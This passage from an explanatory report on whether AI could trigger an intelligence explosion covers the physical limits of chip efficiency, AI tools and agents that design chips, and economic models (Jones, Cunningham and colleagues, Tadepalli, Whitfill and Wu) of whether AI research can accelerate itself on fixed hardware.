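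The model fits the past well, but other models would too, because compute, research staff and ability all grew together. To test the model further, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Ability rose with compute roughly as predicted, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. The larger uncertainty is the assumption that only compute limits research on algorithms. This assumption rules out the software loop from the start, so the delays forecast what happens if that loop fails, but they are not evidence that it will fail.

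A slowdown in spending would not stop progress at once either. If investment stayed at $1 trillion a year, the growth in spending that has driven most of the recent progress would be over. But companies would keep adding chips faster than they retired old ones for several years, and each year's chips would be better than the last. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" around 2029.

### How far chips are from the limits of physics

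The best-known lower limit on the energy of computing comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. University of Cambridge course notes put mainstream chips of the late 2010s about a million times above this minimum. Today's chips are still within a factor of a million of it, according to *Media Monitor*. If efficiency doubled every 18 months, as the course notes assume, closing a million-fold gap would take 30 years. At the more recent pace of one doubling every 2.7 years, it would take 54.

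Ordinary chips will run into other obstacles long before then. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient processors could become with CMOS, the current type of transistor and circuit. They started from Landauer's limit and added the requirements of a working processor. Holding a transistor's state reliably despite random thermal motion takes ten to a hundred times the minimum energy. A single calculation on 4-bit numbers, the shortest that seem practical for training neural networks, requires between 30 and 3,000 transistors to switch.

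The chip must also charge the wires that carry the results. The energy needed to charge a millimetre of wire hardly falls when the wire gets thinner, and it has not improved much in the last one or two decades. Together, these uses of energy limit chips to about 5 × 10¹⁵ calculations per joule, roughly 200 times better than the chips of 2023.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because the number of transistors per calculation is uncertain. But it is a better guide to the next few decades than Landauer's limit. At a doubling every 2.7 years, a 200-fold gain would be used up by the mid-2040s. Training compute has recently grown by the same factor in a little over three years.

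Other technologies could in principle go further. Amir (2026) reports in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that a superconducting memory bit can change its state with about five times the minimum energy that physics requires. But the bit works at −269 °C, and cooling it cancels much of its claimed millionfold advantage over today's chips. The minimum energy is proportional to temperature, so it is about 75 times lower there than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator would release 75 joules of heat into the room for every joule it removed from the chip. The whole system would therefore use at least about five times the room-temperature minimum, and real refrigerators are much less efficient than perfect ones. A single bit also lacks the wiring that uses most of a processor's energy.

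Reversible computing avoids Landauer's limit by never erasing information, so the circuit can recover most of the energy it uses. Ho and colleagues leave it out of their estimate because it would require a fundamental redesign of the hardware. Such machines are physically possible, but that is not evidence that anyone knows how to mass-produce them, or that they would be fast and cheap enough to compete. Moravec was right in 1998 that laboratories already had the next few generations of chips in development, but today's laboratories have several candidate technologies for the 2040s and no clear successor to current chips.

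### Room at the top

Koomey points to a 2020 paper by Charles Leiserson and colleagues, which argues that there is "plenty of room at the top", meaning that software, algorithms and the overall design of chips can be improved without smaller transistors. The phrase plays on the title of the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture on miniaturization, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom".

Moving data can take far more energy than calculating with it. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, one calculation on 16-bit numbers takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching a 16-bit number from main memory takes about 80. A program that fetches a number every time it needs it can use more than 500 times as much energy on memory as on arithmetic. If it keeps each number on the chip and uses it 500 times, memory and arithmetic use about the same amount of energy.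 Neural networks can reuse numbers this way because they multiply large tables of numbers, in which each entry takes part in many calculations.

Chips also contain a lot of circuitry that does no arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has roughly ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit calculation as the multiplication itself seems to need. More specialized designs could remove some of this overhead, but would be useful for fewer tasks. Using shorter numbers also saves transistors, because the circuit for a multiplication grows with about the square of the number of bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes it about 16 times smaller.

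Many of these gains are available only once. Engineers who have gone from 16 bits to 4 can't repeat the step, and a program that already reuses its data well has little left to save. Improvements to the learning algorithms may last longer, since nobody knows how little computation a given ability requires. Koomey adds that companies will have to reorganize to capture the remaining gains, because software developers and chip designers often work for different firms. AI agents that can write code, test it and measure its speed are well suited to much of this optimization work.

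## Whether AI can speed up the making of better chips

AI already helps design the chips it runs on. This feedback loop can accelerate only if AI's help shortens the time between chip generations and the new chips make AI better at the same work. So far AI has contributed most to design, which happens on computers, and least to manufacturing.

Design starts with the architecture, meaning the chip's main parts and how data moves between them. Engineers then write the logic in a special programming language, verify that it works, and turn it into a layout that sets the position of every transistor and wire. For the most advanced chips, this takes 18 to 36 months, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*. A 3 nm design costs $600 million to $650 million, and labour usually accounts for more than half of that.

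### AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve

Google's AlphaChip handles one part of chip layout, deciding where to put large blocks such as memories. It places them one at a time on a grid, then gets a score based on the estimated length of the wires and how crowded the layout is, and improves through reinforcement learning. AlphaChip can practise on older chips before it starts on a new one. It produces layouts in hours instead of weeks or months, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

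Google has used these layouts in several generations of its AI chips, called TPUs. On 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, AlphaChip shortened the wires by 3.2 percent compared with human experts' layouts, as The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports. On 25 blocks of a later chip, Trillium, it shortened them by 6.2 percent.

Other researchers doubt that AlphaChip beats older methods. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) compared it with human experts, a commercial program and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and gradually stops accepting harmful ones. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean pointed out in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the group's first comparison left out AlphaChip's practice on other chips and used about a twentieth as many processes to gather experience. *Nature*, which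 published the AlphaChip results in 2021, reviewed them again after another critic alleged misconduct, and upheld them in 2024.

Cheng and colleagues then repeated their tests with Google's pretrained model, about ten times as many processes and more modern test chips. AlphaChip came closer to the timing targets than annealing in six of nine tests, but annealing produced shorter wires in seven. On large designs, human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of six tests. On one processor design, AlphaChip needed 21,507 processor-hours, while annealing needed 896 and the commercial program needed fewer than three.

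These tests show that AlphaChip isn't better in general, but they can't settle whether it beat Google's own engineers, because Google hasn't released its TPU designs. Even if Google's figures are right, cutting wire length by 6 percent on part of a chip is a much smaller gain than doubling the chip's performance.

Google's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores the changes, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Because engineers also write circuits as code, the same method works on hardware. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that one of AlphaEvolve's circuit changes was included in the design of an upcoming TPU. Google DeepMind (2026) described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing TPUs. In two days it found better rules for choosing which data to keep in fast memory, work that used to take people months.

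The gains Google has measured are mostly in software. AlphaEvolve made one of the core calculations in Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, but this shortened training by only 1 percent, so the calculation must have taken about 5 percent of the training time. Better scheduling also recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity, according to Google Cloud. At the recent rate of improvement in price-performance, new chips provide a gain of that size in about a week.

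### Agents that design whole chips

In 2026, agents began to handle nearly the whole design process. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent, built by the researchers' company, Verkor, that was given a 219-word description of a simple processor. In 12 hours it wrote the logic, tested it against a simulator and produced a finished layout. The processor would be about as fast as an Intel Celeron from 2011. The agent sometimes treated circuits like ordinary software, in which one line runs after another, and once reasoned that fewer lines of code would make the chip faster.

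The agent may have had help from open processor designs in its model's training data. That is less likely for the next project, an accelerator based on a Google algorithm for which Verkor knew of no existing hardware. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor 2.0* that a new version of the agent designed it in about 80 hours. But they had so few simulation servers that they could test the full system only on very short texts, and human review had become the main bottleneck. Review is hard to skip, because the masks that print a 2 nm chip cost more than $30 million and a mistake can mean buying new ones.

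AI agents have also started to work on chip architecture. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) describes Frostbite, a processor that agents at the start-up Architect Labs designed around an unusual model of computation from 1990. People chose the 25 programs it should run well. The team deleted the agents' first specification, which was 141 pages long, because it contained so many physically impossible numbers. In simulation, the final design was 6.02 times as efficient as a simple conventional core on the ten programs the agents had used for tuning, and 3.83 times as efficient on the other 15.

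Architect Labs used AI to design Redwood, a small AI accelerator for robots and drones. According to the company, two people wrote the specification, and AI completed and verified the design in less than two weeks. If the specification changes, the system can rebuild and recheck most of the design within 48 hours. *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！* (华尔街见闻, 2026) reports that AI models running on Redwood have found ways to improve the chip. This is a small working example of the loop in which AI improves the chips it runs on. Architect Labs projects that Redwood will deliver 3.4 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, based on measurements from an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that engineers use to test designs.

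Agents still rely on people and on tools that people made. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 353 layout tasks and found that they understood the concepts much better than they could carry out the work with real design software. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' designs ran 2.6 times as fast if the agents started from a more abstract description, which a compiler translated into circuits, and then refined the result. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents ran 115 simulations, but a person set the goals, suggested directions and decided when to stop.

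Ricursive Intelligence, founded by AlphaChip's creators Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, is the company that most openly aims for the chip loop. In January 2026 it raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Ricursive Intelligence Raises $300M in Series A Funding* (2026). It has since trained its own language model for $32 million, and a variant of that model runs its chip design platform. But the results in the company's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* concern software. Changes to the training recipe let small test models match an open baseline's coding performance with up to 16 times less compute.

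### From a finished design to a running chip

After the design is finished, the work becomes physical. The times below are typical for advanced chips.

| Stage | What AI does now | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, logic and layout | Writes and tests designs, places blocks | 18 to 36 months |
| Masks and lithography | Helps correct mask patterns for the way light spreads | Several weeks for a set of masks |
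| Fabrication | Finds defects, helps adjust machines | Three to five months |
| Packaging and testing | Inspects chips, predicts failures | One to two months |
| Installation | Helps control cooling and schedule computing jobs | Weeks in an existing data centre, about two years with construction |

Krishna and colleagues predict that teams with agents will complete the most complex designs in three to six months. If making the masks, chips and packages takes about six months more, the total would fall from 24–42 months to 9–12 months, or about a third as long. Even if design took no time, manufacturing would still take about six months.

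Faster design alone won't extend Moore's Law, which needs new manufacturing processes. AI can simulate a new transistor or suggest materials for it, but engineers still have to process real wafers to learn whether a factory can make billions of working copies. A full test can take months. New equipment takes much longer to develop. Researchers first experimented with EUV lithography in the 1980s, and chip makers began using it for mass production in 2019.

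### Harder ideas or slower factories

Moore's Law has also needed more and more research. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found the 18-fold rise in effort between 1971 and 2014, measured effort in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. At two years per doubling, those 43 years contain 21.5 doublings, so each doubling took about 14 percent more effort than the one before:

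18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14

This makes little difference to the four-year halving series, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. If each doubling requires 14 percent more work and the researchers work twice as fast, it takes 1.14/2, or 0.57, times as long as the previous one. The intervals are 2 years, 1.14 years, 0.65 years and so on. They add up to

2 / (1 − 0.57) ≈ 4.7 years

Harder ideas therefore delay the explosion by only about eight months. But now suppose that each generation also takes a year to manufacture and install, however fast the researchers think. The time needed for *n* doublings becomes

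*n* + 4.7 × (1 − 0.57ⁿ) years

The second term never exceeds 4.7, but the first grows by a year with every doubling, so the series no longer converges.

| Doublings | Original series | With harder ideas | With a one-year delay | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 3.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 5 | 3.9 years | 4.4 years | 8.9 years | 9.4 years |
| 10 | 4.0 years | 4.7 years | 14.0 years | 14.7 years |
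| 20 | 4.0 years | 4.7 years | 24.0 years | 24.7 years |

On these assumptions, physical delay is by far the bigger obstacle. It turns an explosion into steady exponential growth, with computing speed doubling about once a year, still twice the pace of Moore's Law. A shorter delay would speed up growth, but the series would converge again only if the delay kept shrinking towards zero fast enough. AI would have to keep speeding up the factories themselves, but some steps in making a chip take a minimum amount of time for physical or chemical reasons.

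Manufacturers might also skip generations. If AI found several doublings' worth of improvements while a factory was making one generation of chips, the next generation could include them all. Computing could then grow faster than exponentially, though it would remain finite at every date. Skipping generations is more plausible for chip architecture than for manufacturing processes, where engineers learn a lot from making each generation.

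The growing difficulty of finding new ideas could matter more than the calculation suggests. In the series without a factory delay, it would stop the acceleration only if each doubling took at least twice as much work as the last, and the historical increase is just 14 percent. But Bloom and colleagues' data end in 2014, and density has since fallen behind schedule. As ordinary transistors approach their limits, the next doubling might need a new technology, and a fixed percentage can't predict how much work that would take. The calculation also counts faster thinking as more research effort, although much of the industry's research money pays for equipment and test wafers.

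### Which loop could come first

Davidson and colleagues at Forethought distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion by how much of the industry AI has to improve. In a software explosion, AI improves only its own methods. In an AI-technology explosion, it also improves chip designs and manufacturing processes. In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also expand production by building more chip factories and the equipment and power supplies they need.

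Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to take off first, if it takes off at all, because a company can install a better program almost at once. A new chip has to be made in a factory, and a new factory usually takes years to build. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* suggests that fully automated research could produce dramatically better AI within months, using the chips a company already has. The one-year delay in the extended series supports this order, but it is not evidence that software gains would be large enough.

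Even if better software methods ran out early, AI could still help with the slower loops of improving chips and building more of them. If computing power per chip doubled every year, it would rise about a thousandfold in ten years, compared with 32-fold under Moore's Law. Robots that could build factories would raise total computing power further by increasing the number of chips.

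## Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration on a fixed supply of chips

The software loop avoids the factory delays that hold back the chip loop, but it still has to outpace the growing difficulty of research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues work out what this requires and try to measure it. Two of the paper's nine economists explain in a note for METR (2026) that AI's abilities have grown rapidly for five years, and they wanted to know whether to expect that growth to accelerate.

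### Research without AI

The paper starts from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which people do all the research. Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *L* is the number of researchers, and *dA/dt* is the improvement they make per year:

*dA/dt* = *L*^λ × *A*^φ

The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's efforts. φ measures how past progress affects later research. Earlier discoveries can provide better tools, which raises φ, but they also use up the easy ideas, which lowers it.

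Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

(*dA/dt*) / *A* = *L*^λ × *A*^(φ − 1)

With a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate of efficiency falls if φ is below 1, though progress never stops. The rate is constant if φ is exactly 1, which makes growth exponential, and it rises if φ is above 1. If φ is 0.5, for example, the yearly improvement has only doubled by the time efficiency has quadrupled, so the growth rate has halved.

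Economists have found values well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same. A fixed team of people would therefore improve AI more and more slowly.

### What AI adds

AI gives efficiency a second way to feed back into its own growth. More efficient training produces a more capable model, which adds to the research effort and so leads to further efficiency improvements. To include this feedback, Cunningham and colleagues replace the number of researchers with a broader measure of research effort that combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute.

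The strength of such a chain is the product of its steps. Let *s* be the gain in ability from a given gain in efficiency, and *u* the gain in research effort from a given gain in ability. A gain in efficiency then raises research effort by *u* × *s*, and the yearly improvement by λ × *u* × *s*. Progress accelerates if this and the direct effect of past progress add up to more than 1:

φ + λ × *u* × *s* > 1

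If φ is below 1, subtracting it from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ gives

*r* × *u* × *s* > 1, where *r* = λ / (1 − φ)

This is the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, and *r* is the return to research. Researchers can estimate *r* without knowing λ or φ. If efficiency grows at a steady rate while research effort also grows, the Jones equation implies that *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. A return of 1 means that efficiency doubles whenever research effort doubles.

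### Is one point worth 15 percent?

To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and experimental compute have each grown about threefold a year.

The value of *s* comes from comparing models' scores with their training compute. The ECI rises by 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling. If doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute, the condition becomes

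1 × *u* × 6.5 > 1

so *u* must exceed 0.15. Each ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

If efficiency doubles, the ECI rises by 4.5 points. With a return of 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work as the last. To keep the pace steady, the 4.5-point gain must double research effort, which means raising it by about 15 percent per point, compounded continuously. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

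The available evidence suggests a smaller gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear speed-up. In a later staff survey, Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with AI. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9 percent per point. The strength of the whole loop, *r* × *u* × *s*, is then about 0.56.

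The table shows what different strengths would mean. It assumes that efficiency is tripling every year when the number of chips and people stops growing, that the return to research is 1, and that researchers don't duplicate work.

| Strength of the loop | Increase in research effort when efficiency doubles | Time for the first doubling | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 10.5 months | 22 years |
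| 0.2 | 15% | 10 months | 17 years |
| 0.56 | 48% | 9 months | 7.4 years |
| 1 | 100% | 7.6 months | 3.2 years |
| 1.5 | 183% | 6.4 months | 1.5 years |

The first doubling takes a similar time in every row, so it would be hard to tell from a few months of data whether a loop will fade or accelerate. A loop below the threshold can still matter a great deal, since the first five doublings come far sooner at a strength of 0.56 than at 0.1.

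All three inputs rest on weak evidence. Estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold for pretraining small models to tenfold for the whole training process. At tenfold, the return to research would be about 2.1 instead of 1, which would raise the strength of the loop from 0.56 to 1.18 and reverse the conclusion.

Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew fivefold a year while efficiency still tripled, the return would be only about 0.7. The threefold figure for efficiency comes from data that end before coding agents became common, so the two growth rates may cover different periods.

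The value of *s* reflects the effect of training compute, and better algorithms may not fully substitute for more compute. The weakest input is *u*, because the fourfold speed-up is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also describes engineering tasks, which are only part of research.

But an average over 16 points can hide a rising trend. If AI made researchers only 20 percent faster over the first eight points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the next eight, the recent gain would be about 16 percent per point, almost exactly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect *u* to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So their calculation is better evidence that the loop has been too weak on average since early 2025 than that it is too weak now.

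### Why Naam finds a much larger gap

With a gain of 9 percent per point, the loop is a little more than half as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself. Naam, who uses the same model, concludes that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger. He argues that returns are diminishing sharply despite impressive figures for AI's contribution. He thinks that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

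The model can produce a gap this large if speeding up an engineer adds much less to total research effort. One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, making all of it four times as fast raises total effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Over 16 points, that is about 3 percent per point, or about a fifth of the threshold. If the true speed-up is only twofold, the gain is about 1.5 percent per point, or about a tenth of the threshold.

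Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate *u*, based on what companies spend on running AI researchers. Older data suggest that one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the model. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI, each point raises total research effort by 1.5 to 3 percent. By this estimate, the loop is again five to ten times too weak.

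No company has published this share of its budget, and the estimate of what a point is worth combines two studies of different tasks. But if half the budget went to running AI, each point would be worth 7.5 to 15 percent, and the upper end would reach the threshold. The loop can therefore get stronger just because companies give AI more of the work.

Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same. He was writing in September 2026. Mowshowitz summarizes a later assessment by METR that AI's abilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate.

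### More AI researchers or better ones

The 15 percent threshold covers only gains in ability. Better software can also let the same chips run more AI researchers. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a second loop, in which AI finds ways to run AI with less computing power. The strengths of the two loops add up, so together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could alone.

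In a Forethought paper on whether automating AI research would cause a software intelligence explosion, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume a later stage, when AI already does all the research. Doubling efficiency then doubles research effort, so the product *u* × *s* is in effect 1, and progress accelerates if the return to research alone is greater than 1.

Eth and Davidson put the return between 1 and 4. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI, compares this range with other estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used data on computer vision, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill covered both vision and language models. The last column of the table assumes that AI does all the research without duplicating work, and that nothing else limits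 it.

| Estimate | Central return | Range | Time per doubling, compared with the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, several fields | none given | 1 to 4 | The same to 41% shorter |
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 15% longer |
| Davidson and Houlden, vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 11% shorter |
| Ho and Whitfill, vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 13% shorter |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 28% shorter |
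| Tadepalli, four estimates combined | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 4% shorter |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the amount of acceleration depends on how far above. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take five years at a steady pace, a little over four years with a return of 1.07, and 21 months with a return of 1.89. Of these, only the 21-month case would look like an explosion to people living through it.

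Tadepalli argues that treating research effort as a single quantity is incomplete, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks and distinguishes between capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it gets done on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

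A software explosion needs AI's efficiency and capability to both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI needs very little compute to do its own tasks, but the tasks left to people still limit progress. If only capability improves, AI can take on more and more tasks, but the company has to spread the same number of automated researchers across them.

The first problem resembles Amdahl's law, though it is less severe if extra work on some tasks can partly make up for too little work on others. Under Amdahl's law, automating 90 percent of the work allows at most a tenfold speed-up. In Tadepalli's baseline, which assumes moderate substitution between tasks, the limit is about 370-fold, and reaching it would take an unlimited number of AI researchers.

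Tadepalli estimates capability growth from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that remains for people. This gives a return of 3.45 for capability, where anything above 1 is enough to sustain acceleration.

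Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli combines four estimates of its growth, one from the falling cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance and three from the compute needed for training. Together they imply that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 on a logarithmic scale. Research staff has grown 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86 on the same scale. The return is the ratio of the two logarithmic rates, 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07.

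Tadepalli then varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. That figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion. More usefully, efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 percent of the draws. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest growth in efficiency, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

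The capability estimate assumes that an AI can do every task up to a certain length and none that are longer. Choosing a research direction might take an expert an hour and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. If the tasks that AI can't do are hard for reasons other than their length, the figure of 3.45 is too high. The model also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only a gain in efficiency, which may underestimate its effect.

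### When researchers have to wait for chips

Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips they need for experiments. If those run short, adding researchers may achieve little. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) combine experimental compute *K* and research labour *L* in a standard formula with constant elasticity:

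*F* = [γ *K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) *L*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

*F* is research effort, and γ is the weight given to compute. If σ is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weights, the formula becomes

*F* = 2 / (1/*K* + 1/*L*)

When *K* = *L* = 1, research effort is 1. With ten times as many researchers and the same compute, it is 2 / (1 + 0.1), or about 1.8. As the number of AI researchers grows without limit, 1/*L* approaches zero and effort approaches 2, double its starting level.

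Other elasticities give very different results. The table again holds compute fixed and gives the two inputs equal weights. When σ is 1, the formula takes a different form, and effort rises with the square root of labour. Cotra used this rule to estimate AI's effect on researchers.

| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | With 10,000 times | With unlimited researchers |
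|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | 2,550 times | No limit |

When σ is above 1, a shortage of compute slows the loop, but the condition for an explosion is still a return to research above 1. When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and ideas keep getting harder to find after AI reaches it. Progress can then accelerate indefinitely only if φ is above 1, but in that case a fixed team of people could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

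They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If a company can easily replace labour with compute, it should respond by using much more compute per employee. They found an elasticity of 2.58, which means companies use about six times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute. On this estimate, a fixed supply of chips would not prevent an explosion.

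But results from a small model may not hold for a large one, so Whitfill and Wu tried a second version that counts how many experiments a company can afford to run at close to the size of the leading models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. This version gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

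The same history supports opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as compute. The data are too limited to show which is right. They consist of 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. But OpenAI used about nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs in 2024, according to an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The assumption also makes the number of large experiments a company can run constant, which particularly weakens the second result.

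The best reply to the objection that a fixed supply of chips would limit AI research is that researchers can learn from smaller experiments. If they can predict a large model's behaviour from tests a thousandth of its size, the same chips support a thousand times as many tests. By itself, this is a one-time gain that raises the limit but doesn't remove it. To keep progress accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting how large models behave from small tests.

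AI could also choose experiments better. Suppose a company can run 100 large experiments a year, and two of them lead to useful improvements. If better judgement raised this to 20, research would go ten times as fast without any more chips. Better selection could speed up research at most 50-fold in this example, since every experiment would then succeed, although AI might also come up with ideas that bring larger improvements. A 50-fold gain could change AI greatly even if no further acceleration followed.

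Both replies are weaker if important improvements work only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of models with and without particular innovations, then projected the results to the size of leading models. Tadepalli reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700. The remaining changes contributed a factor of only about 2.6, or 9 percent a year.

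This finding also undermines the assumption that doubling efficiency is as good as doubling training compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model, in which ability equals training compute, *T*, multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*. With 100 units of compute, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further has no effect until the company has more compute. In this model, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could keep inventing better algorithms without producing better AI.

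However, researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies were making their models larger. If companies could get no more chips, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that suit the compute they had, as university groups already do. The fixed supply would still be very large, so AI companies would keep the benefits of scale they already have. Gundlach and colleagues' results are a strong reason not to assume past efficiency gains would continue on fixed hardware, but they don't show that research aimed at fixed hardware would fail.

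### Spurts that stall

A loop can meet the condition for acceleration for a while and then stop meeting it, especially if AI is good at improving some parts of the work but not others. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Halving the compute used by the second step reduces the total from 100 units to 75, a 33 percent gain in efficiency. Halving it again brings the total to 62.5, a gain of 20 percent. The next two halvings add 11 and 6 percent. The total can't fall below the 50 units used by the first step, so efficiency can't more than double unless AI also learns to improve that step.

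Some improvements also have a limit. If a program uses half of a chip's peak speed, optimizing it for that chip can at most double its speed. AI does this kind of work well because a test can measure the result immediately. New network designs may have much more room for improvement, but testing them takes longer and the results are harder to judge.

METR's experiments with NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible, offer some evidence of such a stall. Contributors' labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 percent cut in training time. An AI agent's first improvements cost much less, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The agent's results come from a single run in mid-2026, so they don't show how soon newer models would stop finding improvements. They do show that an AI's cheap early gains can be a poor guide to the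 return on further spending.

A stall need not be permanent. Before it stalls, a spurt might produce AI that can improve the part of the research process limiting progress, which would start another spurt. Progress could then come in bursts, at an average pace that depends on how often people or AI remove the next obstacle.

The time each loop takes also limits how sharp a spurt can be. The equations assume that each improvement helps the next search immediately, but a company may have to train a new model first. Ord considers this delay crucial. If every generation took at least three months and doubled ability, growth could never exceed 16-fold a year. Progress could still be faster than exponential if each generation brought a larger gain than the last, and AI could shorten the delay by updating existing models instead of training new ones.

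Progress may also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI's help with research. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. If AI's help with research had caused this second change, one might expect the leading models overall to have sped up twice, to four times the original pace. Instead, each company sped up once. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, in which case its faster progress would be weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

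## How much AI already speeds up AI research

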